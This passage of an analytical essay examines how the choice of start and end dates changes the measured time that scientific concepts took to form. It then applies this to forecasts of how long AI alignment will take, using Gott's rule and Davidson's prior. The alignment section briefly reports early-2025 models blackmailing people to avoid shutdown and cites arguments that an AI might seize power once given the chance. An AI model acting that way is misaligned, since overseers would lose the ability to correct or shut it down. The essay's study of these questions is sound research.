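Moving the start back to a precursor lengthens some durations far more than others. Energy and computability take 32 times as long when we count from Leibniz, the precursor in both cases. The derivative takes only about twice as long when we count from Fermat, because Cauchy's answer already came 89 years after Berkeley's question.

Entropy is an exception if Jaynes completed the concept in 1957. Using that date would raise the median duration, measured from late start to late end, from 25.5 to 49.5 years, because no case lies between 27 and 75 years. The choice of end date would then change the median almost fourfold, which is still far less than thirteenfold.

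If we start the derivative with Archimedes, around 250 BC, the time to Cauchy increases from 186 years to 2,072. The mean duration from early start to early end across the six concepts then rises from about 144 years to 458, which is longer than five of the six took. The median stays at 168 because the derivative was already in the slower half.

This protection has limits. If we start energy with Lagrange's equation of 1788 instead of Leibniz's argument of 1686, energy takes 59 years rather than 161, and the median falls from 168 to 117. Starting with Lagrange is a far less eccentric choice than starting with Archimedes, but it changes the median more because energy was one of the two middle cases.

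### Whether mathematics is slower

With two concepts per field, the median is the same as the average.

| Average, in years | Physics | Mathematics | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late start to early end | 10 | 48.5 | 17.5 |
| Late start to late end | 19 | 75.5 | 47 |
| Early start to early end | 101 | 221.5 | 108.5 |
| Early start to late end | 110 | 248.5 | 138 |

Mathematics is the slowest field in every row, and physics is the fastest. Perhaps this is because physicists get quicker feedback from experiments, while mathematicians can keep using a vague idea as long as it gives correct answers, as they did with the derivative.

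But the figure of 48.5 years is the average of two very different cases. Computability took 8 years from late start to early end, the second fastest of the six concepts, and the derivative took 89, by far the slowest. Any field that contained the derivative would come last in that row. Even paired with energy, the fastest case, the derivative would give an average of 47 years, and no pair from the remaining four cases averages more than 19.5. Any field that contained the derivative would also come last in the second row.

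These data can't support a ranking of the fields. The four rows reuse the same six concepts and 24 dates, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. The division into fields is also a little arbitrary, since Galton was studying heredity when he found correlation and Neyman was working on crop trials.

Six cases are also few for estimating a median. If they were a random sample of all concepts of this kind, each would have an even chance of falling below the true median. The chance that all six fall below it would be 1 in 64, and the chance that all six fall above it would be the same. There would therefore be about a 97% chance that the true median lies between the shortest and longest of the six durations, which are 5 and 89 years when measured from late start to early end.

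### Finished concepts and famous ones

The six cases all have an end date, because we can't measure how long a concept took to form without one. The table therefore leaves out questions that still lack a satisfactory answer, which makes concept formation look faster than it is.

Suppose that four other questions, just as serious as these six, have each been open for more than 90 years. Consciousness might be one. However long they end up taking, they would be the four slowest on the list. The ten durations from late start to early end would then be 5, 8, 11, 15, 24 and 89 years, and four of more than 90. The median would be 56.5 years instead of 13. With six such open questions, we could say only that the median was at least 89 years.

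Fame probably works in the opposite direction, because historians write about concepts with long or dramatic histories rather than ideas that a competent person defined within a month of needing them. If, for example, a concept that took twice as long were twice as likely to become a well-known case, we would correct for this by weighting each case by one divided by its duration. Energy would then count three times as much as entropy, and the median from late start to early end would fall from 13 years to 8.

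Both corrections are made up, and replacing them with real ones would require a list of concepts that no one has. They have opposite effects, but we have no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Fame also affects the early start in particular, because historians search more for the precursors of a concept that has become important and are likely to find earlier ones. Durations measured from the early start therefore partly reflect how much historians have searched.

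### What survival analysis can repair

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient dying or a machine failing. It has methods for handling two kinds of incomplete data.

Data are *censored* when we know only limits for a duration. If a scan in March shows no tumour and a scan in September shows one, the tumour appeared between the two scans. Statisticians call this interval censoring. A patient who is still alive when a study ends after five years is also censored, because we know only that she survived more than five years.

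Data are *truncated* when some cases could never have entered the records. Someone who studies only death certificates learns nothing about people who are still alive, not even how many there are.

Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that a concept forms within *t* years of the first explicit question. If a concept took between *a* and *b* years, the probability of that observation is *F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*). If a question has been open for *c* years, the probability is 1 − *F*(*c*). Statisticians choose the *F* that makes all the observations together most probable. This lets them use inexact dates and include questions that are still open.

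Truncation also needs correcting, because counting only answered questions makes durations look shorter than they are. Suppose that half of all questions are answered within 20 years and 80% within 100. Of the questions posed a century ago that now have answers, 50 in every 80 were answered within 20 years, which is 62.5% rather than the true 50%. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the probability of each visible case by *F*(*c*), the proportion of all questions answered within *c* years, where *c* is the longest duration that could have been visible.

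Interval censoring is the easiest problem to handle here. The table below gives the shortest and longest durations from late start to early end that the disputes over individual dates seem to allow.

| Concept | Main table | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5 | 0, if Mayer asked and answered at once | 16, Mohr to Rankine |
| Entropy | 15 | 4, ending in 1854 | 17, starting in 1848 |
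| Derivative | 89 | 39, starting with the Berlin prize | about 129, starting with Nieuwentijt |
| Computability | 8 | 8 | 19, starting with Hilbert's lecture |
| Correlation | 11 | 0, if only the general question counts | 19, starting in 1869 |
| Causal effect | 24 | 24 | 59, ending with Cox |
| Median | 13 | 6 | 19 |

The median would be 6 years if every dispute were settled in the way that shortens the duration, and 19 if every dispute were settled the other way. Disputes over the dates in these two columns would therefore move the median by only a few years, as long as historians kept to the same two rules, while switching to the early start moves it by 155 years.

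Survival analysis can't determine which rule to use, because *F* describes the time between two kinds of event, and someone has to choose those events before estimating *F*.

It also can't correct for fame unless we know how fame depends on duration. We can correct for truncation because we know the cut-off is today, and a concept that hasn't formed by then has no end date. Fame has no such cut-off. Even with the correction for truncation, we can't tell from finished cases alone how many questions take longer than the longest duration the records could show. Only a list of open questions could help with that.

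Some questions are never answered because they are bad questions. Chemists once wanted to know how much caloric weighs, and they lost interest when they stopped believing in caloric. Survival analysis can allow for a share of cases in which the event never happens, such as patients who are cured of a disease and so never die of it. But while a question is still open, we usually can't tell whether it is a bad question or will just take a long time to answer.

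Finally, the standard methods assume that the cases are independent, but these six are linked, so they contain less information than six independent cases would. Thomson worked on both energy and entropy, and Yule used Galton's correlation in his study of pauperism.

### Project Hindsight looks back 20 years

In the 1960s two US government agencies disagreed about the value of basic research, partly because one chose to look further back than the other. The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending had led to better weapons. In Project Hindsight, teams of specialists examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missile, a torpedo, a cargo plane and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had not used, and traced each advance back to the "events" that produced it. An event was a new idea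 together with the work that first tested it.

The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), classifies 91% of its 710 events as research in technology and 9% as science. The teams found very little evidence that recent undirected research, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, had improved any weapon. The few cases they did find, in fields such as nuclear physics and statistics, had comparatively large benefits.

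However, the teams counted only work done after the Second World War, so they looked back about 20 years. Survival analysis calls such data truncated. According to the same report, directed basic research typically took nine years to reach a weapon, while undirected research could take 20 years or more. A 20-year window would therefore include most of the directed research but miss much of the undirected research.

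The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned that nobody could draw valid conclusions from the project about the long-term value of undirected research, which it thought had been immense over 50 years or more. It added that if one counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in these weapons, the total would far exceed the number of recent events.

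To find out whether another team would get the same results, the project had two teams trace the same torpedo. One found almost 40% more events than the other, but its list included about 90% of the other team's events. The two lists were also very similar in who had paid for the work and who had done it. This is good evidence that the method was reliable, but it doesn't show that 20 years was the right window, because both teams used that window.

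### TRACES looks back 50 years

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in the United States, commissioned a reply from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES) covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by freezing them in place.

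TRACES looked back about 50 years, and sometimes further. Its history of ferrites, the magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory, begins with research on crystals in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events in the study were "non-mission" research, done without any particular application in mind. This research was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

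The TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from the window. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with only 38% of the events in research with a specific application in mind. Out of 100 events, 70 would be non-mission, and a 20-year window would keep 21 of these. If the other 30 were spread over time like the events in research with an application in mind, the window would keep about 19 of them. Non-mission research would then make up just over half of the remaining events instead of 70%. The true share would probably be a bit lower, since the other 30 events include development work, which tends to come late.

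So a shorter window would have made basic research look less important in TRACES, but its share would still have been far above Hindsight's 9%. The rest of the gap must have other causes. One is that Hindsight studied improvements to existing kinds of weapon and ignored whatever the older model already used, while TRACES studied new products. Another is that each TRACES team classified its own events with little guidance, and work on a new material could count as non-mission research in TRACES but as technology in Hindsight.

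Both studies also counted events, which gives a minor component the same weight as the transistor. Hindsight's own report acknowledges that equal weights make sense only within a single weapon system. Counting events is therefore a poor way to measure the value of research, whatever the time window.

### The later defence of Hindsight

Hindsight's defenders have argued that its 20-year window was long enough. In the timelines for its weapons, events become rarer the further back one looks from about five years before a system's development. If the window had cut off much of the history, they say, there should have been more events near its edge.

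This is a reasonable check, but it works better for technology than for science. Nine out of ten events in Hindsight were technological, so its timelines mostly show when the technological work happened. In TRACES, the non-mission research came earlier than the rest. The same could have been true for weapons without affecting Hindsight's timelines much. Old work is also harder to trace, because people forget it and files go missing.

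The defenders make a better point when they say the two studies were about different things. A new product like the video recorder may well depend heavily on fairly recent science, while the next version of a missile depends mostly on engineering. Nobody has done a 50-year study of weapons starting from the 1960s, but the defenders predict that it would give much the same result as Hindsight did, since it would no longer include the early science behind aircraft and engines.

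Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, takes Hindsight's side more strongly. He describes the Defense Department's work as objective and the National Science Foundation's studies as "very unscientific". That seems unfair. The foundation had an interest in the answer, but so did the department, which concluded that it had paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge in its own weapons. Hindsight also had no control group. Its teams studied only equipment that had succeeded, although the report mentions that the Navaho missile, which never entered service, was a rich source of useful technology.

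A fixed window would have a similar effect on the six concepts. If historians looked back 20 years from each early end, they would find the late starts for energy, entropy, computability and correlation, but miss Berkeley and Yule. With 50 years they would also find Yule, Carnot and Bravais, but would still miss Berkeley, Fermat, Leibniz and Hume. No concept could then appear to have taken more than 50 years to define, however long people had worked on it.

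## The dates assumed in arguments about how long alignment will take

Hindsight and TRACES both state how far back they looked. People who use the history of science to argue about AI alignment rarely do, though their arguments depend just as much on the choice of dates. Some count from the first hint of an idea and others from the first exact question, and they disagree about what would count as finishing. Alignment is also hard to date, with candidates for its start ranging from 1960 to 2014.

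### Archimedes, Faraday and ideas that people can pass on

In MIRI's 2018 strategy update, Nate Soares argued that people can have mostly correct intuitions about a subject long before anyone makes them precise. He credited Archimedes with useful work in both integral and differential calculus thousands of years before others could easily learn the subject. This overstates Archimedes' work on the derivative. Soares's other example was that Maxwell put into three lines what had taken Faraday hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams.

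Soares gave no dates for Faraday and Maxwell. Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, and Maxwell published his equations in 1865, 34 years later. But Maxwell's paper has twenty equations, and Oliver Heaviside didn't reduce them to the short modern form until the 1880s. If concept formation ends when the idea becomes easy to pass on, it took over 50 years for Faraday and Maxwell's case and about 2,000 years for Archimedes's.

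Soares's examples differ widely, but that isn't a serious fault because he wasn't offering a forecast. He wanted to show that a field builds quickly once its ideas can pass accurately from one researcher to another. The point when this becomes possible is a sensible end date for concept formation, and it is close to the early end of the range.

He also described a much shorter case from his own field. In 1998, he recalled, discussions of AI risk went in circles around objections such as "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a 14-year-old could skip those discussions by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book came out in 2014, 16 years after the discussions he recalled, but it explains why advanced AI might be dangerous better than it explains how to align it. MIRI still thinks the field lacks an explanation of how to align such AI. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast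 and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, with anything like the field's current understanding.

### Clean problems and messy ones

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, assumes a much later start date. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he imagined writing down algorithm problems at random. He thought many would be impossible, many of the rest would take a year of effort, and many of those left would take ten or a hundred years. He found it rare for a cleanly stated problem to still seem really hard after society had worked on it for ten years. One exception he gave was factoring numbers into primes, where people keep finding slightly better methods.

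Christiano counts the time from when someone states a problem exactly to when someone finds an algorithm or proves that there is none. The decision problem fits this well, since the proof that no method exists came only eight years after the problem was published. He also considers arbitrary problems instead of famous ones, which avoids some of the bias towards dramatic histories. But there are famous exceptions, such as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It is about as cleanly stated as a question can be, and it has been open since 1971.

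Christiano's figures changed as people repeated them. He spoke of years "of effort", but the interviewers' summary described many problems as "solvable within 100 years". Rohin Shah, summarizing the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that clean problems were usually solvable in 10 years. These claims are quite different, because a hundred years of effort could mean a century of work by a whole field or one year of work by a hundred people.

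Shah accepted the claim about clean problems but denied that alignment is one. He wrote that nobody has a formal statement of alignment that doesn't rely on intuitive concepts such as "optimization" or "trying to do something", so alignment may take longer. Christiano had already allowed for something like this. He thought that if alignment was really hard, it was probably because every clean version of it was impossible, and that what remained might just be many separate jobs.

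The decision problem supports Shah more than it first seems to. It looked clean in 1928, but "procedure" still had only an intuitive meaning, and defining it was the hardest part of the work. If alignment is in a similar state, or a worse one, Christiano could be right about every clean problem and still leave out most of the time alignment needs, because the period he counts would not have started yet.

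By November 2026, Christiano thought no current approach on its own had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hoped instead that AI systems would find the solution themselves while they rapidly improved (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. If AI systems do most of the research, a hundred years of effort could take far fewer calendar years, and historical durations would be a poor guide to how long alignment will take.

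### Counting generations

A commenter on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective altruism, counted a field's age from the arrival of its founders. In the commenter's account, the founders' ideas attract young researchers, who at first only add details. A younger generation often takes 20 to 30 years to develop serious criticisms, so a demanding new field usually needs at least 30 to 40 years to mature. The commenter put the age of alignment at 10 to 15 years, "depending on when we start counting", and concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35.

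The subtraction is wrong. A field that needs 30 years and is 15 years old has 15 to go, and one that needs 40 and is 10 years old has 30 to go, so the answer should have been 15 to 30 years. The commenter's figures would be right for a field that was five years old.

The start date matters more than this slip. If a field needs 30 to 40 years to mature, alignment would have 5 to 15 years left in 2026 counting from 2001, and 18 to 28 counting from 2014. Counting from 1960, it should have matured by 2000 at the latest.

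The estimate is fairly reasonable. The commenter's rule is close to measuring from late start to late end, which gives a median of 25.5 years for the six historical cases. It also seems plausible that people who built their careers on a set of ideas are slow to give them up. But four of the six concepts took less than 30 years by this measure, and Turing, who defined computability in his early twenties, did not have to wait for an older generation to lose interest.

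### Counting person-years

The 2026 post that compared alignment to the Apollo programme measures work in person-years instead of calendar years. It dates work on steam engine safety from around 1700, when the first ideas about steam power appeared, to around 1900, when engines were reasonably safe. That work took an estimated 15,000 to 30,000 person-years. Rocketry took about 3.5 million person-years from the rocket equation to the end of Apollo. Alignment has had between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years since 2001, and the author guesses that it is 10 to 20 percent done. All these figures are rough, and most are estimates from AI models.

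The start date matters much less when work is measured in person-years. If 20 people had worked full time on alignment from 2001 to 2014, they would have done 260 person-years of work, under 3% of the author's middle estimate of 10,000. Leaving those years out would hardly change the amount of work counted, but it would cut the *elapsed time*, the years between the chosen start and today, from 25 years to 12.

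Counting in person-years also hides an inconsistency. The author dates steam engine safety from the first ideas about steam power, before there were many boilers to make safe. By the same rule, alignment should start with the first ideas about AI, in the 1950s at the latest. This would be a serious mistake in calendar years, but it changes little in person-years because so few people were involved.

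The guess of 10 to 20 percent is more doubtful, because it requires knowing the total amount of work. Dividing the work so far by the share done gives a total of anywhere from 18,000 to 270,000 person-years. The method also assumes that people's work adds up. The post that the EA Forum commenter was replying to argues that it doesn't, because leading alignment researchers tend to set off in new directions and rarely speed one another up. If each direction needs 30 years of study, hiring more people to start new ones doesn't shorten that time.

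Person-years are a suitable unit if alignment resembles air safety or nuclear safety, as the 2026 author expects, where people add one precaution after another until the result is safe enough. They are less suitable if the field lacks a concept. The history of steam includes both kinds of progress. Clausius took only 15 years to get from his question to the definition of entropy, while making boilers safe took about 200 years.

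### Tries instead of years

*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the time available to align artificial superintelligence (ASI) matters less than whether researchers can retry. It says humanity probably wouldn't have much trouble with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that researchers with three hundred years and no retries would very likely agree on a wrong theory. A hostile superintelligence would then leave nobody to correct the theory. It gives the example of astronomy, where most scholars believed that the Sun goes round the Earth until Galileo saw moons going round Jupiter.

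Astronomy supports this only partly. In 1609, the year before Galileo published his discovery, Johannes Kepler showed that Mars moves round the Sun in an ellipse. He used measurements that Tycho Brahe had made without a telescope, so better use of existing evidence could also correct a false consensus. Still, Brahe's measurements took decades, and there was no limit on how many mistakes astronomers could make.

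Soares makes a better argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Newton's mechanics passed almost every test for two centuries, but anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit. In the same way, an AI that has no chance to seize power in the laboratory may behave differently once it has a real chance.

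In this argument, the end date is when a theory survives its first dangerous use. None of the six historical concepts had to pass such a test, and Church and Turing needed no experiment at all. So even if we can use this history to estimate when people might be able to state the alignment problem exactly, we can learn little from it about whether their first solution would work.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who left the field because he expects current methods to be enough, also thinks the number of attempts matters more than the number of years. Transformer quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects AI to improve smoothly, and new models to cost so much that none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the relevant case is the supplement's hundred years with retries, and the work might take much less time than that.

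People can disagree strongly about how difficult alignment is without disagreeing as much about how dangerous AI is. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records an August 2026 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, said he expected the alignment of superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. Yet Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

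### Progress without new concepts

People who think existing concepts are enough for alignment have little reason to start counting from 1960, or even 2014. The evidence they care about comes from recent language models, and some of the progress they cite took only months.

In January 2026 Jan Leike of Anthropic published *Alignment is not solved* in his newsletter, Aligned. He reported large improvements between May and November 2025 in automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Some models from early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added targeted training data, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards such behaviour fell almost to zero in its tests. Anthropic did not have to define agency first, just as Euler did not need Cauchy's definition to calculate how a spring vibrates.

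Leike does not think this settles the matter. People can still read and understand what today's models produce, and he calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. He wants to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take over the work. He had a similar plan at OpenAI in 2023, when his new team gave itself four years to solve the problem, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The four years began when the team was founded. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, so the deadline never got a fair test.

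Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", whose results are difficult to judge. Deciding whether a new definition captures the right idea seems to be such a task. Automation could therefore speed up the measurable parts of alignment research well before it helps much with forming concepts. Leike thinks researchers can work around such weaknesses, for example by letting models try many ideas and filtering the results.

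### When work on alignment began

| Possible start | What appeared | Elapsed time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener's warning about the purposes of machines | 66 years |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* | 25 years |
| 2014 | MIRI's first research agenda | 12 years |

Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that some machines might act too fast for people to stop them. He said that anyone who starts such a machine should be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want. He is a better precursor than most in the historical cases, because alignment researchers still quote his warning as a statement of their problem. But he did not ask what it means for a machine to have a purpose, and few people took up the problem over the next forty years. 1960 is a good early start date, but counting all 66 years since then would overstate how long people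 have worked on the problem.

*Creating Friendly AI* turned the warning into the problem of designing an AI whose goals stay benevolent while it improves itself. MIRI's agenda then divided that problem into parts that mathematicians could work on. Some of these turned out to be like Christiano's clean problems. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. By 2018 Soares also had a solution to the original version of another problem in the agenda, but he had not yet published it.

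Choosing a late start is harder because it depends on which question the finished concept answers, and nobody knows that while the concept is unfinished. In 1930, nobody could have said whether the history of computability would start with Hilbert's question of 1900, his lecture of 1917 or the textbook of 1928, because that depended on what Church and Turing would later define. Any late start date for alignment is therefore partly a guess about the solution.

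If the solution is mainly a way of giving a machine the right goals, 2001 is a reasonable choice. It is like choosing Yule for causal effects, since he asked the practical question before anyone asked for a definition. If the solution is an account of how a mind can reason about a world that it is part of, which was a main theme of MIRI's agenda, 2014 is better. Soares's remark of 2018 counts against 2014, because if nobody could yet name the problem precisely, there was no precise statement of it in the agenda either. It seems best to use 2001 and keep 2014 as the main alternative.

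### What might count as the end

The most natural end date would be when the field accepts a definition, and researchers have proposed some. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) aims to control an AI's motivations well enough to prevent rogue behaviour even when the AI could succeed at it. This goal makes clear what success would look like, but "motivations" is as intuitive a word as those Shah complained about. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short description of research on the foundations of agency, reports that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts and treats many of its problems as searches for definitions.

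The right definition may already be in print, just as Neyman's definition of causal effects was published long before most statisticians used it. If Wyeth is right that most of the concepts already exist, the early end date for alignment could already have passed, and the remaining work would be to recognize the definition and learn to use it.

Agreement between independent definitions would be better evidence, as it was for computability in 1936. Soares imagines something similar for a mature science of artificial minds. Several teams would first show that they understood existing systems, for instance by writing small programs by hand that do part of what a trained AI does, and by predicting strange failures before anyone saw them. Regulators would have good theories to choose between only after that. Alignment researchers tend to pursue their own approaches, which may slow them down but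 would make any eventual agreement between their definitions harder to dismiss as a shared mistake.

The field could also end up with reliable practice and no agreed definition. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) notes that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Soares complains that AI companies are "diluting" the word "alignment" by applying it to superficial results. If the standard fell in this way, an end date based on practice could be too early.

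Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025. He considers most current models fairly well aligned. In early 2024 he had listed three ways models might learn bad goals. The first is training on text alone, and he has since lowered his estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%. The second is that further training brings out a harmful character, and so far the harmful characters have been easy to spot. The third, which worries him most, is training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, and when he wrote, developers had done little of it. Alignment's success so far therefore owes something to easy cases, as did some of the reliability of eighteenth-century calculus.

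*Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* argues that alignment will never end because it is something people maintain, as parents keep adjusting to a growing child. The work probably won't end, but that doesn't rule out an end date for forming the concepts it needs. Inspectors still check steam boilers, but 1900 is a reasonable end date for steam engine safety because they knew by then what to check. Alignment hasn't reached that point, because nobody yet knows what to check in a system whose work people can't understand.

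## How far the choice of dates moves a forecast for alignment

In 2026, work on alignment is 12, 25 or 66 years old, depending on whether it began in 2014, 2001 or 1960. The six historical concepts took a median of 13 years from the late start date to the early end date, or 196 years from the early start date to the late end date. Depending on which dates we use, our rough estimate of the chance that people will complete the concepts alignment needs within the next ten years ranges from 3.5% to 45%.

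In the formulas below, *h* is the number of years ahead (always 10 here), *n* is the elapsed time for alignment, and *M* is the median of the past cases. All the formulas assume that the concepts are still incomplete, so they don't help someone who thinks the right definitions have already been published.

### A constant hazard

A constant hazard means that the chance of success is the same every year, however many years have already passed. Radioactive atoms behave like this. Half of a sample decays in one half-life, half of the remainder decays in the next, and an old atom is no closer to decaying than a new one. If concepts form in the same way, the chance that one forms within *h* years is

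1 − 2^(−*h*/*M*).

With a median of 13 years, this gives 41% for the next ten years. With a median of 196 years, it gives 3.5%. The formula doesn't include the elapsed time *n*, so the date when work on alignment began doesn't affect the forecast. The dates chosen for the past cases affect it a great deal, because they determine *M*.

The research group AI Impacts found a roughly constant hazard for mathematical conjectures. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* explains that the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The share still open follows a smooth curve with a half-life of 117 years, so about 1 in 170 open conjectures is resolved each year. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it. This would make old conjectures look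 easier than they are, and could hide a hazard that falls with age.

The six concepts fit a constant hazard less well. Under a constant hazard with a median of 13 years, fewer than 1 concept in 100 would take as long as the derivative's 89 years, and the chance of at least one such concept among six would be only about 5%. It seems more likely that some concepts are much harder than others. If so, a long wait is evidence that the concept is a hard one, and the forecast should fall as *n* grows.

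### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long something will last without using past cases. He thought of it in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, according to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critical paper by the physicist Carlton Caves. Gott assumed that his visit came at no special moment, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall would stand for another 24 years if a quarter of its life was over, and for another two years and eight months if three quarters were. It came down 20 years after his visit, which is within that range.

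Gott published the general rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Something that has lasted *n* years will end within the next *h* years with probability

*h* / (*n* + *h*).

This gives 45% for alignment if work began in 2014, 29% if it began in 2001 and 13% if it began in 1960. The calculation doesn't use the median of the past cases.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) agrees that if we pick something in progress without knowing its age, it is equally likely to be in the first or second half of its life. But once we know its age, we also need to know how long such things usually last, and we should base the forecast only on the durations it hasn't already outlived. If every concept took exactly 30 years to form, one that was 25 years old would be certain to be complete within ten years, but Gott's rule would put the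 chance at only 29%.

In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning again by 2005, and they won that year. Caves points out that if each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the figure would have been 26%. One win can't show which estimate was better, but Gott's rule doesn't account for the number of teams, which was clearly relevant.

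Gott, in *Space Longevity*, defends the rule with a study of the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993. The rule's 95% ranges were right for 94.55% of them. Caves would also expect this result, because the leaders in power on any one day are at all stages of their time in office. It doesn't show that the rule works for leaders at any particular stage, such as those who have just taken office.

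We can apply Caves's method to the six concepts. Measured from late start to early end, three took more than 12 years, and one of those, entropy, was complete within another ten, so the ten-year chance would be 33%. Only the derivative took more than 25 years, and it was still incomplete after 35, which would make the chance 0%. Measured from early start to late end, four took more than 66 years, and all four were still incomplete after 76, so the chance would again be 0%. The zeros aren't credible, because six cases are too few for this method without a formula to fill the gaps.

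Sevilla and Erdil (2022) reach Gott's formula by a different route in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, where they look for a forecast that doesn't change when we count in days instead of years. They warn that the formula does badly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have not been watching for long. Someone who accepts the median of 196 years and dates the start of alignment to 2014 is in this position, and should not take the 45% seriously. Caves would use the rule only for things with "no identifiable time scales", so it suits someone who thinks we can learn nothing about alignment from the historical cases.

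### Davidson's prior

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses both past cases and elapsed time to estimate when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Tom Davidson wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He treats each year of research as a trial that may succeed or fail. The forecaster chooses a probability of success for the first trial and lowers it after every failure.

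Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 13. In the version Davidson prefers, we act as if we had already seen 13 trials, one of which succeeded. He calls this imaginary success a "virtual success". After 25 real years without success, we have one success in 38 trials, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 38. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1 in 39. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

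37/38 × 38/39 × … × 46/47 = 37/47,

or 79%, which leaves a 21% chance of success. In general, the chance of success is

*h* / (*M* + *n* + *h* − 1).

This uses 1/*M* as the first-trial probability. Strictly, a median of 13 years requires 1 in 14, but the correction changes each result below by less than one percentage point.

Davidson took 1 in 300 as his central first-trial probability and 1956 as the start of AI research, which gave him 64 failures by the end of 2020. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches his report.

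Using one virtual success is also a choice. Using fewer gives real failures more weight, which makes sense if the past cases vary too much to be a reliable guide. Davidson favours values between a half and one. If we use a half and keep the median at 13 years, the 21% falls to about 14%. Using a half is easy to defend because the six concepts vary so much, from 5 to 89 years.

### The results

The table gives the chance of completing the concepts within ten years.

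| Start of work on alignment | Constant hazard, *M* = 13 | Constant hazard, *M* = 196 | Gott's rule | Davidson's prior, *M* = 13 | Davidson's prior, *M* = 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 (*n* = 12) | 41% | 3.5% | 45% | 29% | 4.6% |
| 2001 (*n* = 25) | 41% | 3.5% | 29% | 21% | 4.3% |
| 1960 (*n* = 66) | 41% | 3.5% | 13% | 11% | 3.7% |

Davidson's prior seems the most reasonable of the three, since it uses the past cases and still lowers the forecast after a long wait. Under it, the dates of the past cases matter more than the date for alignment. If work on alignment began in 2001, changing the past cases' median from 13 to 196 years divides the chance by about five. Moving alignment's start from 2014 to 1960 divides it by at most 2.6.

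Davidson found that the start date makes little difference if the first-trial probability is below 1 in 100. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, his estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4.8% if research began in 2000, 4.2% if it began in 1956, and still 2.3% if it began in 1650, when philosophers were starting to describe thought as a system of symbols. With 1 in 50, his estimates for the same three dates were 19%, 12% and 3.7%.

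His finding applies to alignment if the median is 196 years but not if it is 13, because 66 failures are unsurprising only when the chance in any one year is low. The finding also doesn't make dating unimportant in general, since the first-trial probability here comes from the historical durations, which depend on the start date chosen for each past case.

### The same rule for past and present

The start dates for the derivative and for alignment should be chosen by the same standard. Starting the derivative with Fermat corresponds to starting alignment with Wiener, which pairs the median of 196 years with an *n* of 66 and gives 3.7% under Davidson's prior. Starting the derivative with Berkeley corresponds to starting alignment with an explicit question, in 2001 or 2014, which pairs the median of 13 years with an *n* of 25 or 12 and gives 21% or 29%.

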